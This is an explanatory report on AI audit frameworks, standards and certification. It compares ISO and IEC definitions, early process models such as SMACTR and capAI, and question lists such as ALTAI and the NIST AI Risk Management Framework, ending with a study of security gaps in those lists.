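# AI auditing frameworks and standards: what they cover and how mature they are

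## Audits, process models, standards and certification

An AI audit is a structured, evidence-based examination of an AI system, or of the organisation responsible for it, against stated criteria. The idea comes from financial and safety auditing. Modern financial auditing dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts, and safety auditors have long checked whether factories and airlines comply with the law and their own rules. Since 2018, professional associations, researchers, governments and standards organisations have published many documents on how to audit AI.

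Most of these documents are called "frameworks", a term that covers very different things. One may be a list of questions for an auditor to ask, while another may set requirements specific enough that an independent body can check a company against them and issue a certificate. Much of the vocabulary for telling them apart comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology.

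### The parts of an audit

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining evidence and judging from it how far the criteria are fulfilled. What is being examined is called the object. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for the whole field, the object can be almost anything, including a product, process, dataset, claim, person or organisation.

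Between August 2023 and May 2024, for example, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited companies that make AI tools for finding, scoring and selecting job candidates. It published the results in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). If one of these companies sells a tool that scores CVs, the object of the audit is the company's handling of personal data in that tool. The criteria are the requirements of UK data protection law, which the ICO sorted into ten areas, from information security to human review of the AI's outputs. The evidence is policies, design documents, system specifications, and interviews with privacy and technical staff.

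A finding is the result of comparing evidence with a criterion. For instance, the ICO found that some tools inferred candidates' gender or ethnicity from their applications, or just from their names. It judged these guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias, and the companies often had no lawful basis for making them. ISO calls such a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity, or a "non-compliance" if the requirement is legal. The conclusion is the audit's overall result, which the auditors reach by considering all the findings in light of the audit's purpose. In the ICO's audits, each company received its own report. The ICO made 296 recommendations in total, of which the companies accepted 97% in full and the rest in part.

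Under these definitions, the criteria must exist before the audit starts, because otherwise the auditor cannot know what information to collect. The evidence is normally a sample, because an audit has limited time and money. The ICO therefore describes its findings as a "snapshot in time", which is a limitation when the maker of a tool may retrain it a month after the audit.

Much of the work called auditing does not fit this pattern. Social scientists use "audit study" for a field experiment, such as sending employers matching applications under different names and counting the replies. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) stays close to that tradition. It treats an audit as an empirical study that compares a system's behaviour with expected behaviour, as part of a wider effort to hold someone accountable. The expectation need not be a written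 requirement. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) takes the narrower view that an effective external audit must end in a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, so that other people can act on it. An investigation without a pass mark cannot support a certificate, though it can still expose serious harm.

### First, second and third parties

Audits are classed as first-, second- or third-party, but ISO and most AI researchers define these categories in incompatible ways. ISO classifies audits by the auditor's interest in the organisation. A first-party audit is performed by the organisation itself. A second-party audit is performed by somebody with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer checking a supplier. A third-party audit is performed by an independent body, such as a certification company. AI researchers mostly classify auditors by contract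 instead. The field scan *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) defines second-party auditors as contractors and counts auditors as third parties only if they have no contractual relationship with the audited organisation. Hartmann and colleagues use the same division.

The two schemes disagree about some of the commonest cases:

| Who does the audit | ISO and IEC | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own audit team | First party | First party |
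| A consultant doing the developer's internal audit under its control | First party | Second party |
| An employer checking the supplier of its hiring tool | Second party | No separate term |
| A certification company that the developer pays | Third party | Second party |
| An academic or journalist with no contract | Third party | Third party |

Even the standards are not quite consistent on where regulators fit. ISO classes statutory and regulatory audits as third-party, while ISO/IEC gives regulators that protect consumers as an example of a second party.

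The term "third-party audit" has caused at least one public dispute. Pymetrics, which sells candidate-screening software, paid for an audit by outside researchers and used that term to market the resulting peer-reviewed paper. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports that many researchers objected in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

The dispute reflects a trade-off between access and independence. In-house teams can see everything, but their results rarely reach the public. Outsiders without a contract can publish what they like, but according to Hartmann and colleagues they typically have little access to the data or the model and must reconstruct the system's behaviour from outside. Paid outside auditors fall between the two, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that they may cater to their clients. ISO/IEC defines independence as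 freedom from another's control or authority, so a fee alone does not rule it out, though the critics' worry is understandable. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes remedies that include rules against selling other services to the same client, legal liability for false assurance, and government selection of auditors. Certification depends on the ISO meaning of "third party", which the sections below use.

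### Examining a process and testing a system

An auditor can look at an AI system or at the way an organisation runs it. ISO/IEC defines a test as determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. For the CV-screening tool, a tester might feed in pairs of CVs that differ only in the candidate's name and measure the difference in scores. Someone still has to set the criterion by deciding how large a difference is too large.

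An audit of the organisation instead examines the company's management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and reviews it uses to direct an activity. The auditor checks whether the company has made anyone responsible for running such tests, whether they run on schedule, and what staff did the last time the result was bad.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* describes two audits of companies that sell candidate screening, which used very different methods. Researchers hired by pymetrics examined the company's code and tested how it performed on deliberately biased data. The consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue by assessing documents and interviewing people inside and outside the company. The ICO's audits were closer to ORCAA's, since they relied mainly on documents and interviews.

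Neither method can replace the other. A company may follow its testing procedure exactly and still sell a biased tool, if the procedure checks for gender bias but the tool is biased by age. A tool may also do well in today's test while its maker has no way of noticing if next month's version does worse. Test results can be evidence in either kind of audit, and a thorough audit will usually need some.

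### Five kinds of "framework"

The documents that carry this name fall into five kinds, although a single publication may mix them:

- Question lists contain prompts for an auditor, such as "On which groups of candidates did the developer test the tool?" They generally leave open what would count as a good enough answer.
- Process models describe the steps of an activity, their order and what each step produces. For an audit this might mean agreeing the scope, collecting documents, running tests and writing the report.
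- Management-system standards set requirements for an organisation: it must, say, assign responsibility for bias testing and keep the results. ISO/IEC 42001, the first certifiable management standard for AI, is one of these.
- Product standards set requirements for the system itself, for example a maximum difference in scores between groups of candidates, measured in a specified way.
- Standards for auditors set requirements for the people and firms that do the checking, covering matters like competence, impartiality and reporting. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to bodies that certify management systems, is the most important one here.

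A company can conform only to something that states requirements. ISO's auditing guidelines give advice, so nobody can be certified against them. For the same reason, a question list or a process model does not lead to certification as it stands.

Rules for AI are also easy to confuse with rules for auditing AI. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) distinguish AI standards, which cover what systems must do or what vendors must do with them, from AI audit standards, which cover how auditors should work. They think fixed standards for AI go out of date too quickly to be safe to rely on, and propose a permanent board to keep revising the rules for audits. Their argument concerns who should maintain the standards for auditors, and would apply even if everyone agreed on what a good CV-screening tool looks like.

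### From a standard to a certificate

Conformity assessment is the general term for showing that something meets specified requirements. A company can do this for its own product or system, and ISO/IEC calls the resulting statement a declaration. If a third party makes the statement, the result is certification.

Certification involves three kinds of organisation. A standards body writes the requirements. A certifier audits the company against them and issues the certificate. An accreditor checks the certifier, and accreditation is its formal statement that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. ISO only writes standards, so no company can truthfully claim that ISO has certified it.

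The certifier follows a fixed sequence. It selects what to examine, gathers information through audits, tests or inspections, reviews whether that work was adequate, decides whether the company has met the requirements, and then issues its statement. It later repeats some of the checks, a process called surveillance, to see whether the certificate should remain valid, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate. A one-off audit report includes no such follow-up. Surveillance may be the most valuable thing a certificate adds for AI systems, because they change often, but the certificate is still not a legal guarantee.

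Certification requires a scheme as well as requirements. A scheme is a set of rules and procedures that describes the objects to assess, identifies the requirements and provides the assessment method. A person or organisation, called the scheme owner, must develop and maintain it. Without a scheme, two certifiers could use the same standard but do quite different amounts of work before issuing the same certificate.

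Certifiers of management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, certifiers of products follow ISO/IEC 17065, and accreditors follow ISO/IEC 17011. UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, has been developing accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 for firms that certify AI management systems. Accreditors in different countries also need a reason to trust each other, so they cooperate through the Global Accreditation Cooperation. It took over from two older international bodies on 1 January 2026, according to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. UKAS reports that a single recognition arrangement among the Cooperation's members has replaced the two earlier ones.

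Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO cautions that an unaccredited certifier is not necessarily a bad one. But the customer then needs another way to judge it.

The chain also needs people who can do the work, and for AI they are scarce. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reported in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025 that AI assurance firms had trouble finding talent and keeping pace with AI development. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the department considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the firms' processes, and accrediting the firms. It chose to start with individual professionals and left the other two options as longer-term goals.

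### Coverage and maturity

Two questions apply to every framework: how much does it address, and how far has it come?

A framework's coverage has four dimensions: the risks it addresses, the parts of the system it examines, the stages of the system's life it applies to, and the audit tasks it includes. The ICO's recruitment audits, for example, dealt with privacy, security, accuracy and fairness, all from the standpoint of data protection law. They examined training data, outputs, human review and supplier contracts, and followed tools from development into use. The audit tasks ranged from document review to follow-up visits or checks with some of the companies. The audits excluded generative AI and tools that process biometric data, such as emotion detection in video interviews. Broad coverage indicates little about depth, because a question list that mentions bias once and a product standard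 with a measured limit on bias both count as covering it.

Maturity is how far a framework has moved from an idea towards something that certifiers and courts can rely on. It has five stages, each of which leaves public evidence:

1. Proposed: the authors have published the framework.
2. Used: people other than its authors have applied it to a real system.
3. Issued: a standards body has formally adopted and published it.
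4. Certifiable: accredited bodies can issue certificates against it.
5. Recognised in law: a law or regulator gives legal effect to following it.

The European Union gives some standards an especially strong form of legal recognition. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request to support EU laws. Once a harmonised standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. EN 18286, Europe's first AI standard written to support a law, was drafted for such citation.

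This ordering is specific to this report, and no standards body has adopted it. Frameworks can skip stages. A standards body can issue a document that no outsider has yet tried on a real system, and a legislature can require a kind of audit for which no accredited certifier exists. A framework at a higher stage is not necessarily better, since an academic proposal may address risks that a certifiable standard omits.

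In this field, "maturity" also commonly describes organisations rather than frameworks. A maturity model rates organisations, for example by how well established their procedures for managing AI are. ISO uses the word this way when it advises auditors to adapt their approach to the maturity of an organisation's management system. An organisation's maturity is independent of the maturity of the framework it uses, so a company with excellent procedures may be working from a framework that nobody else has ever used.

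## The first step-by-step audit models, 2018 to 2022

Between 2018 and 2022, auditors and researchers published several process models for AI audits. Five of them recur in later reviews: Andrew Clark's machine-learning audit (2018), SMACTR (2020), Z-Inspection (2021), capAI (2022) and GAFAI (2022). The intended auditor varies, from a bank's internal audit department to an outside team of ethicists and doctors.

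### Clark's machine-learning audit

In January 2018, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and managers, published the article *The Machine Learning Audit* (Clark, 2018). Clark, then principal machine learning auditor at the US bank Capital One, observed that auditors had no standard procedure for machine learning and proposed adapting one that data scientists already used.

That procedure is the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, or CRISP-DM. Hanneke and Clifton (2023), in *Data Mining Process*, describe it as an effort funded by the European Community to develop a common framework for data mining, the search for patterns in large datasets. Clark calls it arguably the industry standard, which practitioners follow in substance even if they have never consulted it. An auditor can therefore expect to find roughly the same six phases in most projects:

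1. **Business understanding.** The auditor asks what the model is for and which facts about each case it should use. For a loan model, these might include income, job title and education. Clark expects this phase to be fairly easy to audit.
2. **Data understanding.** The auditor asks where the data are stored, what each variable means, and whether any variables conflict or introduce bias. A correlation matrix, which shows how strongly each pair of variables moves together, can help here. It might reveal that postcode closely tracks race.
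3. **Data preparation.** Data scientists usually have to put variables on a common scale. The standard method replaces each value *x* with *z* = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation, which gives the same result whether someone recorded the temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Clark explains the technique but gives the auditor no specific check. The natural question is whether the team did this work correctly.
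4. **Modelling.** The auditor asks whether the developers kept separate data for training and testing, traditionally in an 80/20 split. Without separate test data, they may not notice that the model has fitted its training data too closely and will do badly on new cases. The auditor also asks whether the company can explain the model's decisions as well as its use requires.
5. **Evaluation.** The auditor asks whether the model meets the company's goals without violating its principles. A model with 90% accuracy may still discriminate by race, so Clark considers this arguably the most important phase for an audit.
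6. **Deployment.** The auditor asks whether the service performs as required and looks for technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. For example, developers may pile hand-written corrections on top of a poorly trained model until nobody can tell which changes to the model would improve it.

In the main test of the evaluation phase, which requires little mathematics, the auditor invents a set of cases, feeds them to the model and looks for suspicious differences in the results. For a loan model, Clark suggests combining three kinds of neighbourhood, three income levels and three ethnic groups, which makes 27 imaginary applicants. (Clark gives the total as 84, but that is the number of ways to pick any three of the nine values, including combinations with three ethnicities and no income.) The auditor should submit the same applicants several times to check that the answers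 are consistent.

This method works even for neural networks, whose decisions are hard to explain, because the auditor only compares inputs with outputs. But the number of cases grows quickly with the number of variables. Clark notes that a real model may also use credit scores and employment history. Five variables with three values each produce 243 combinations. Clark sets no limit on how much the results may differ between groups, so the auditor has to decide what counts as bias.

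Clark wrote mainly for internal audit departments. In an earlier article, *Machine Learning Audits in the 'Big Data Age'*, Clark had argued that internal and external auditors were well placed to check algorithms for businesses and regulators. In the 2018 procedure, Clark assumes that the audited team will cooperate and that the auditor can examine its data, development choices and model. A generalist can do a high-level review, but Clark thinks a thorough check of data preparation, modelling and evaluation usually requires programming and statistics. The loan model is an illustration, and Clark reports no audit of a real system.

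The article had some influence within the profession but did not become a standard. ISACA's *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) credited Clark with pioneering the approach but found no mature framework for AI audits and virtually no widely adopted precedents. ISACA later published a two-part guide to machine learning for auditors, covering the technology and its compliance risks. Another article in its journal, *A Proposed High-Level Approach to AI Audit*, still found no universal method. Outside ISACA, the vendor Monitaur drew on the 2018 adaptation of CRISP-DM in its *Machine Learning Assurance Whitepaper*.

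### SMACTR

SMACTR's stages divide up the audit itself, rather than the building of a model as Clark's phases do. The audit runs alongside development and ends before launch. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, proposed it in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* because outside audits tend to happen after a system has already harmed people. They wanted a dedicated team of the developer's own employees to do the audit, which makes it a first-party audit in ISO's terms.

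The criteria are the company's published AI principles. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that critics find such principles vague, but suggest using them in the absence of more formal standards. To make the principles usable in an audit, they borrow failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) from safety engineering and the design history file from the medical device industry. FMEA is a systematic search for the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each failure. A design history file records how the manufacturer developed a product and dealt with its risks.

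SMACTR stands for scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An "artifact" here is a document that the audit uses or produces. Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an imaginary consultancy, Company X, whose client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. Company X's principles are transparency, justice, safety, responsibility and privacy.

**Scoping** establishes what the product is for, whom it might affect and which principles apply. The product team provides its requirements and a statement of its principles. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which identifies possible harms and their severity. For the photo booth, they foresee little beyond inconvenience and some dissatisfied or excluded customers.

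**Mapping** identifies who is building the system and how its parts fit together. The auditors review existing records, interview engineers and begin the FMEA. They produce a stakeholder map, a map of the development process and a report on their interviews. At this stage the smile detector starts to look less harmless, because it may fail more often for autistic people or for people from cultures with different norms about smiling in photographs.

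**Artifact collection** brings together the documents that the auditors need for testing. The auditors use a checklist to find missing documents, which they can write themselves or require the product team to write. Two important documents are the model card, which describes a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, and the datasheet, which describes how a dataset was collected and what it contains. Company X's detector uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The datasheet shows that 58.1% of the people in it are female, a fairly even split, but that 77.8% are no older than 45. One possible misuse listed in the model card is treating a smile as proof that a person is happy.

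During **testing**, the auditors try to make the system fail. They use the FMEA to choose inputs, such as altered photographs designed to confuse the detector. They then chart each risk as high, mid or low according to its likelihood and severity. In the photo-booth example, the detector performs worse for some underrepresented groups, which conflicts with the principle of justice. It also processes images of faces, which raises a privacy risk. Raji and colleagues published completed templates for this example, but these contain no experimental results.

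In the **reflection** stage, the auditors compare the findings with the principles and agree with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks. The auditors collect the records in an algorithmic design history file and summarise them in a final report. Company X then decides whether to approve the product. It might first retrain the detector on more varied faces, make the automatic trigger optional and off by default, and tell customers how it stores their photographs.

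The same procedure can lead to a very different result in a second invented case, where a client wants a tool to screen families for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. Raji and colleagues think Company X might have to delay or cancel this project. The strongest reason to do the audit internally is that the company can stop a product before anyone uses it.

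SMACTR depends on an in-house team's access. Raji and colleagues note that internal financial auditors typically have unrestricted access to records and people, and they expect AI auditors to examine training data and intermediate model versions too. But internal auditors share their employer's interests, and Raji and colleagues warn that audits could become "acts of reputation management". They consider internal audits only one part of a wider system of checks.

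SMACTR also leaves several important decisions to the company. It does not specify which systems need an audit, and the auditors choose the tests to suit each product. It sets no general limit on unequal performance. Raji and colleagues ask how close to parity a classifier must be, and suggest that ethics might someday adopt thresholds like those for tolerable risk in safety engineering. Until then, two teams could get identical test results for the smile detector and disagree about whether to launch it. Both cases in the paper are hypothetical, so neither is evidence of how well the procedure works in a real company.

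### capAI

Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022), a group largely based at the University of Oxford, designed their procedure around the EU AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The proposal would require providers of high-risk systems, such as tools for recruitment or credit scoring, to complete a conformity assessment before putting them on the EU market. Most could do the assessment themselves under a procedure called internal control, set out in Annex VI of the draft. Biometric identification systems would generally need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation authorised to do this work.

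The draft EU AI Act described what companies had to achieve but gave little guidance on how to carry out an internal assessment. *capAI* (2022) was meant to provide that guidance. A company following it produces three documents: an internal review protocol, a summary datasheet and an external scorecard.

The internal review protocol contains 40 items, arranged by the five stages of a system's life. Each item names the person who should answer it, and most ask for supporting evidence. These examples show the level of detail:

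| Stage | Items | Example of an item | Evidence | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 9 | The team has defined performance criteria | Requirement specification | Project manager |
| Development | 11 | The team has checked that the data are representative, relevant and accurate | Data impact assessment | Project manager |
| Evaluation | 11 | The team has tested the model on extreme values and protected attributes, such as gender | Short description of performance | Data scientist |
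| Operation | 7 | Users have a way to complain or suggest improvements | Short description of the process | Product owner |
| Retirement | 2 | The company has a strategy for the risks of shutting the system down | Outline of the strategy | Top manager responsible for AI |

The completed protocol is confidential, although the company may disclose it to a business partner or use it as evidence in a legal dispute. The summary datasheet contains the information that the draft Act required for a public EU database, including the provider's contact details, the system's purpose and the countries where it is available.

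The external scorecard is an optional summary for customers and other outsiders. It covers the system's purpose, the company's values, the data and governance. In Floridi and colleagues' example, a fictional retailer uses AI to recommend products. Its scorecard shows that the system uses customers' gender and age, and lists the executive in charge and the date of the next review. It does not show whether the recommendations work equally well for men and women. Floridi and colleagues suggest adding a numerical risk score, but their example does not include one.

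*capAI* is intended mainly for the provider's own staff, although a notified body could also use it. Users need access to the development team, test results and plans for running the system. Floridi and colleagues say auditors must be independent of day-to-day management, but accept a separate department within the company as independent. In the protocol, however, the people who build and run the system confirm that they have done their own work properly. Project managers alone answer 15 of the 40 items. The audit is therefore independent only if someone else checks their evidence.

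The protocol also lets the company set its own pass marks. One item is whether the model meets the established performance criteria, which the company chose at the design stage. Floridi and colleagues accept that no solution will satisfy every ethical concern, but they do require companies to state how they handle conflicts between values.

There is little public evidence of how the procedure performed in practice. According to the *Assessment* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, the researchers were validating it with firms, but the page names no firms and gives no results. In a student thesis at Leiden University, van Schaik explored turning the procedure into software, arguing that companies needed guidance to use it well. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) included it, under the title *capAI*, in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy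 AI. This makes the procedure easier to find, but is not evidence that companies have adopted it.

The procedure also dated quickly because it was closely tied to a draft law. Floridi and colleagues promised regular updates, but the last revision of *capAI* on record is from July 2022, two years before the EU adopted the final Act. A company using the 2022 version now has to compare it with the final text. More recent guidance includes the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025), which explains the assessments under the Act as adopted.

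### GAFAI and Z-Inspection

Markert, Langer and Danos (2022) propose GAFAI, the Generalized Audit Framework for AI, for machine learning in areas where failures threaten safety or security. They argue that existing standards and audit schemes do not fully cover the problems specific to machine learning, such as its lack of robustness and transparency. They start with general requirements and refine them for each application. For example, a robustness requirement might become a limit on how many pedestrians a car's camera may miss in fog.

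This brings GAFAI closer to a set of audit criteria than the other models. Refining the requirements is the hard part, because deciding what the limit should be takes detailed knowledge of the system and its application. Markert and colleagues intend the framework to help make systems auditable, which is useful both to developers preparing for an audit and to auditors. They describe their approach as conceptual, so it is best read as a proposal for future audits.

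Z-Inspection is more open-ended and relies on discussion among people from different fields. Roberto Zicari and colleagues introduced the process in *Z-Inspection®* (2021), using the definition of trustworthy AI from an expert group that advised the European Commission. They intended the process for many sectors, including business, healthcare and government.

The OECD's *Z-Inspection®* entry describes the main steps. An interdisciplinary team examines claims about the system and the evidence for them. It develops socio-technical scenarios, which describe how people might use the system in a particular setting and what could go wrong. The team then relates the problems to ethical principles and recommends ways to reduce the risks. It uses its own judgement to choose the scenarios and balance conflicting principles.

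Zicari, van Halem and Bassett paid unusual attention to who may do the inspection. In *Z-inspection*, they set three conditions for starting work. The inspectors must have no conflict of interest with the organisation, and none with the vendors of the tools they plan to use. They must also assess their own potential bias. Failing the vendor condition alone only restricts the use of the tools concerned, but failing either of the others stops the inspection. Although the inspectors are meant to be independent, they still need the organisation's cooperation to examine the evidence behind its claims.

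*Assessing Trustworthy AI in Times of COVID-19* (2022) examined a real system, unlike SMACTR's hypothetical photo booth. A hospital in Brescia, Italy, had been using the system experimentally in its radiology department since December 2020 to score how badly COVID-19 had affected patients' lungs. The assessors used Z-Inspection to look for ethical, technical and medical problems. This showed that a team could apply the process to a working medical system, although the assessment took place after the hospital had started using the AI. Researchers have continued to use the process. The University of Brescia's *Z-inspection® initiative* page describes a laboratory affiliated with the project and a licence that lets others share and adapt the process for non-commercial purposes.

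### How practising auditors use published frameworks

Accountancy firms have used published frameworks more as sources of questions than as procedures to follow from start to finish. For *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sewandono (2023) interviewed three auditors at a large accountancy firm in the Netherlands, each of whom had worked on about three AI audits. The auditors would agree on the main themes with a client, collect questions from several frameworks, and ask the client for evidence on each question. They struggled to decide which questions were relevant and to combine them into a coherent audit.

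Sewandono responded by merging the questions from fourteen frameworks, including Clark's model, SMACTR, capAI and GAFAI, into a single list. CapAI contributes 40 questions and GAFAI only ten. Sewandono then tried the list in a mock audit of Public Eye, a system that Amsterdam uses to monitor crowds. Twenty people at the site ranked the topics they cared about, which narrowed the list to questions on privacy, transparency and fairness. This made the audit more manageable but discarded the order of work that the original models had provided. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, later singled out that order as a strength of SMACTR, capAI and GAFAI, but criticised the three models' reliance on static documents.

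## Question lists from auditors and public bodies

Professional associations and public bodies wrote some of the longest question lists for AI audits. When Sewandono sorted the fourteen frameworks by origin, those from auditing and regulatory organisations tended to be the most extensive, while academic ones usually focused on particular aspects of trustworthy AI. Some of these lists are for auditors, and others are for organisations that build or use AI, which may go through the questions without an auditor.

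### Guidance for auditors

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) is an international association for auditors who work inside the organisations they examine. It published a three-part work on AI in 2017, which makes its framework one of the earliest. The version in its *Global Perspectives and Insights* has three components (AI strategy, governance and the human factor) and seven elements, including cyber resilience, AI competencies and data quality.

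The IIA (2024) updated its framework in September 2024 with more material on generative AI. The framework now has three domains: governance, management and internal audit. The IIA recommends that auditors first ask how the organisation uses AI, because many organisations do not manage AI centrally. The auditor talks to the data science team or the IT department, follows up with other departments, and helps management build an inventory of which tools are in use, who uses them and who supervises them. Later questions include how the organisation tests its AI for bias before and after launch, and whether executives have decided who is responsible for AI risks.

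The IIA says internal auditors' main goals are to assess how the organisation makes sure its input data are accurate and to understand how it checks the output. It does not expect them to master the technology, and they can hire specialists to examine algorithms. An auditor could meet these goals without personally testing a model.

The framework ends with a checklist that has a blank column for each item's status or result. The IIA describes it as a quick-start guide that auditors should adapt to their organisation. The IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* add four questionnaires for members, on board oversight, internal audit's coverage of AI, risk assessment and management's controls. In 2026, IIA Belgium described these tools as a recent addition.

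The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the Dutch central government's spending and policies, published its algorithm framework in January 2021. Its questions cover governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as access rights. Each topic includes ethical questions. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Court reported that only three of the nine met all its basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked their crime-prediction system for bias. Unlike most users of these lists, the Court can demand access to government systems and publish what it finds.

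NOREA, the Dutch professional association of IT auditors, also issued its guiding principles for investigating trustworthy AI in 2021. In Sewandono's appendix, which breaks each framework into individual items, NOREA's principles take up about four pages, the Court's framework three, and the IIA's original framework one.

IT auditors already had standard lists for ordinary computer systems. Sewandono compared the AI frameworks with four of these lists and concluded that an AI audit has to cover a broader range of topics, because AI systems affect more kinds of people in more complicated ways. Auditors could use software that monitors a model's performance to answer some of the technical questions automatically, but not the questions about human oversight or the effects on society.

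### Lists for organisations that build or use AI

Z-Inspection uses the definition of trustworthy AI from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group that the European Commission set up in 2018. In July 2020 the group published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI), a list of questions based on the same definition. More than 350 stakeholders had taken part in a pilot of an earlier version, according to the European Commission.

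ALTAI is for self-assessment, and its questions fall under seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The expert group recommends that the questions be answered by a mixed team, which could include developers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. Before starting, the team should assess how the system affects fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression.

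The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and lists desired outcomes instead of questions. NIST groups the outcomes under four functions. "Govern" covers responsibility for AI risks, "map" identifies the risks, "measure" assesses them and "manage" deals with them. One outcome under "measure" is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. The organisation decides how much bias is tolerable. A companion Playbook suggests actions for each outcome, and NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024.

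Fraunhofer, a German network of applied research institutes, published its AI Assessment Catalogue in 2021. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, describe it as a detailed questionnaire with six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Assessors first judge how serious the risks are in each dimension. They then collect technical data and documents for each criterion and use this evidence to argue that the system is trustworthy. To assess fairness, for example, they need the demographic make-up of the training data and the model's accuracy for each group.

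### Questions for reflection and questions that a system can fail

Some items on these lists are meant to make people think. Others have an answer that an auditor could show to be wrong. Both ALTAI and the IIA's 2024 checklist contain a mixture, as these paraphrased items show:

| List | Prompts reflection | Can be failed |
|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | Did you consider other definitions of fairness before choosing this one? | Can you trace which data the system used to make a certain decision? |
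| IIA checklist | The AI strategy is consistent with the organisation's values | All employees complete training on the acceptable use and risks of AI |

A developer can truthfully answer yes to the fairness question after thinking about it for five minutes, and no obvious evidence would prove the answer wrong. An auditor can test the answer to the question about tracing data by picking ten decisions at random and asking the developer to produce the data behind each one. If the developer can do so for only seven, the answer is no. An auditor can check the IIA's training item just as easily by comparing the training records with the payroll.

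Even a question with a factual answer may be very easy to satisfy. ALTAI includes the question "Did you red-team/pentest the system?", which refers to simulated attacks to find weaknesses. A company could answer yes whether it hired specialists for a month or asked an intern to try a few attacks one afternoon. To be usable as an audit criterion, the question would have to specify the types of attack, the testers' qualifications and the results that count as a failure.

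The easiest questions to check may not be the most important. Another item in ALTAI is whether users might rely on the system too much. This is a serious risk in a hospital, but perfect training records would reveal little about it. A hospital could turn the question into a test by planting ten wrong recommendations in a training exercise and requiring nurses to reject at least nine. But that test would suit only one kind of system, and the hospital would need to justify choosing nine. A list meant for every sector can hardly include such details.

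The expert group wanted ALTAI to encourage "thoughtful reflection to provoke appropriate action", and it allowed organisations to select the relevant items or add their own. It also stated that it could not guarantee that a system assessed with the list would meet the seven requirements. A completed ALTAI form is therefore a record of what a team thought about, not proof that the system is safe.

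### A search for security gaps

Organisations sometimes rely on such documents for security guidance, although they were written for broader purposes. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) examines how well NIST's framework, ALTAI, and the ICO's AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit provide that guidance.

Five researchers independently read each document line by line and recorded a "security concern" wherever following a recommendation exactly as written could weaken security or expose sensitive data. They largely agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.90. This measure of agreement allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Four outside experts then reviewed some of the concerns, giving priority to the most serious. A concern passed this review only if at least three experts supported it.

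Most of the concerns were about vagueness. NIST's material refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and the ICO toolkit recommends, but does not require, mapping how data flow through a system. Processes described in too little detail were the largest category for both NIST (32 of 78 concerns) and ALTAI (19 of 28).

The researchers rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, then multiplied the two. A likely problem (4) with critical consequences (3) would score 12 out of a possible 20. From these scores they calculated four metrics:

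- The Risk Severity Index (RSI) is the average score of a document's concerns.
- The Root Cause Vulnerability Score (RCVS) is the share of the total score that comes from one category of concern, such as ambiguous wording.
- The Attack Vector Potential Index (AVPI) multiplies each category's share of the concerns by its RCVS and adds up the results.
- The Compliance-Security Gap Percentage (CSGP) is the percentage of concerns with a high or extremely high risk rating.

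| Document | Concerns | RSI | Average RCVS | AVPI | CSGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 10.54 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 69.23% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 10.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 80.00% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 9.21 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 75.00% |

The metrics do not support Madhavan and colleagues' conclusions that ALTAI is the most exposed to attack and that the ICO toolkit leaves the largest gap between compliance and security.

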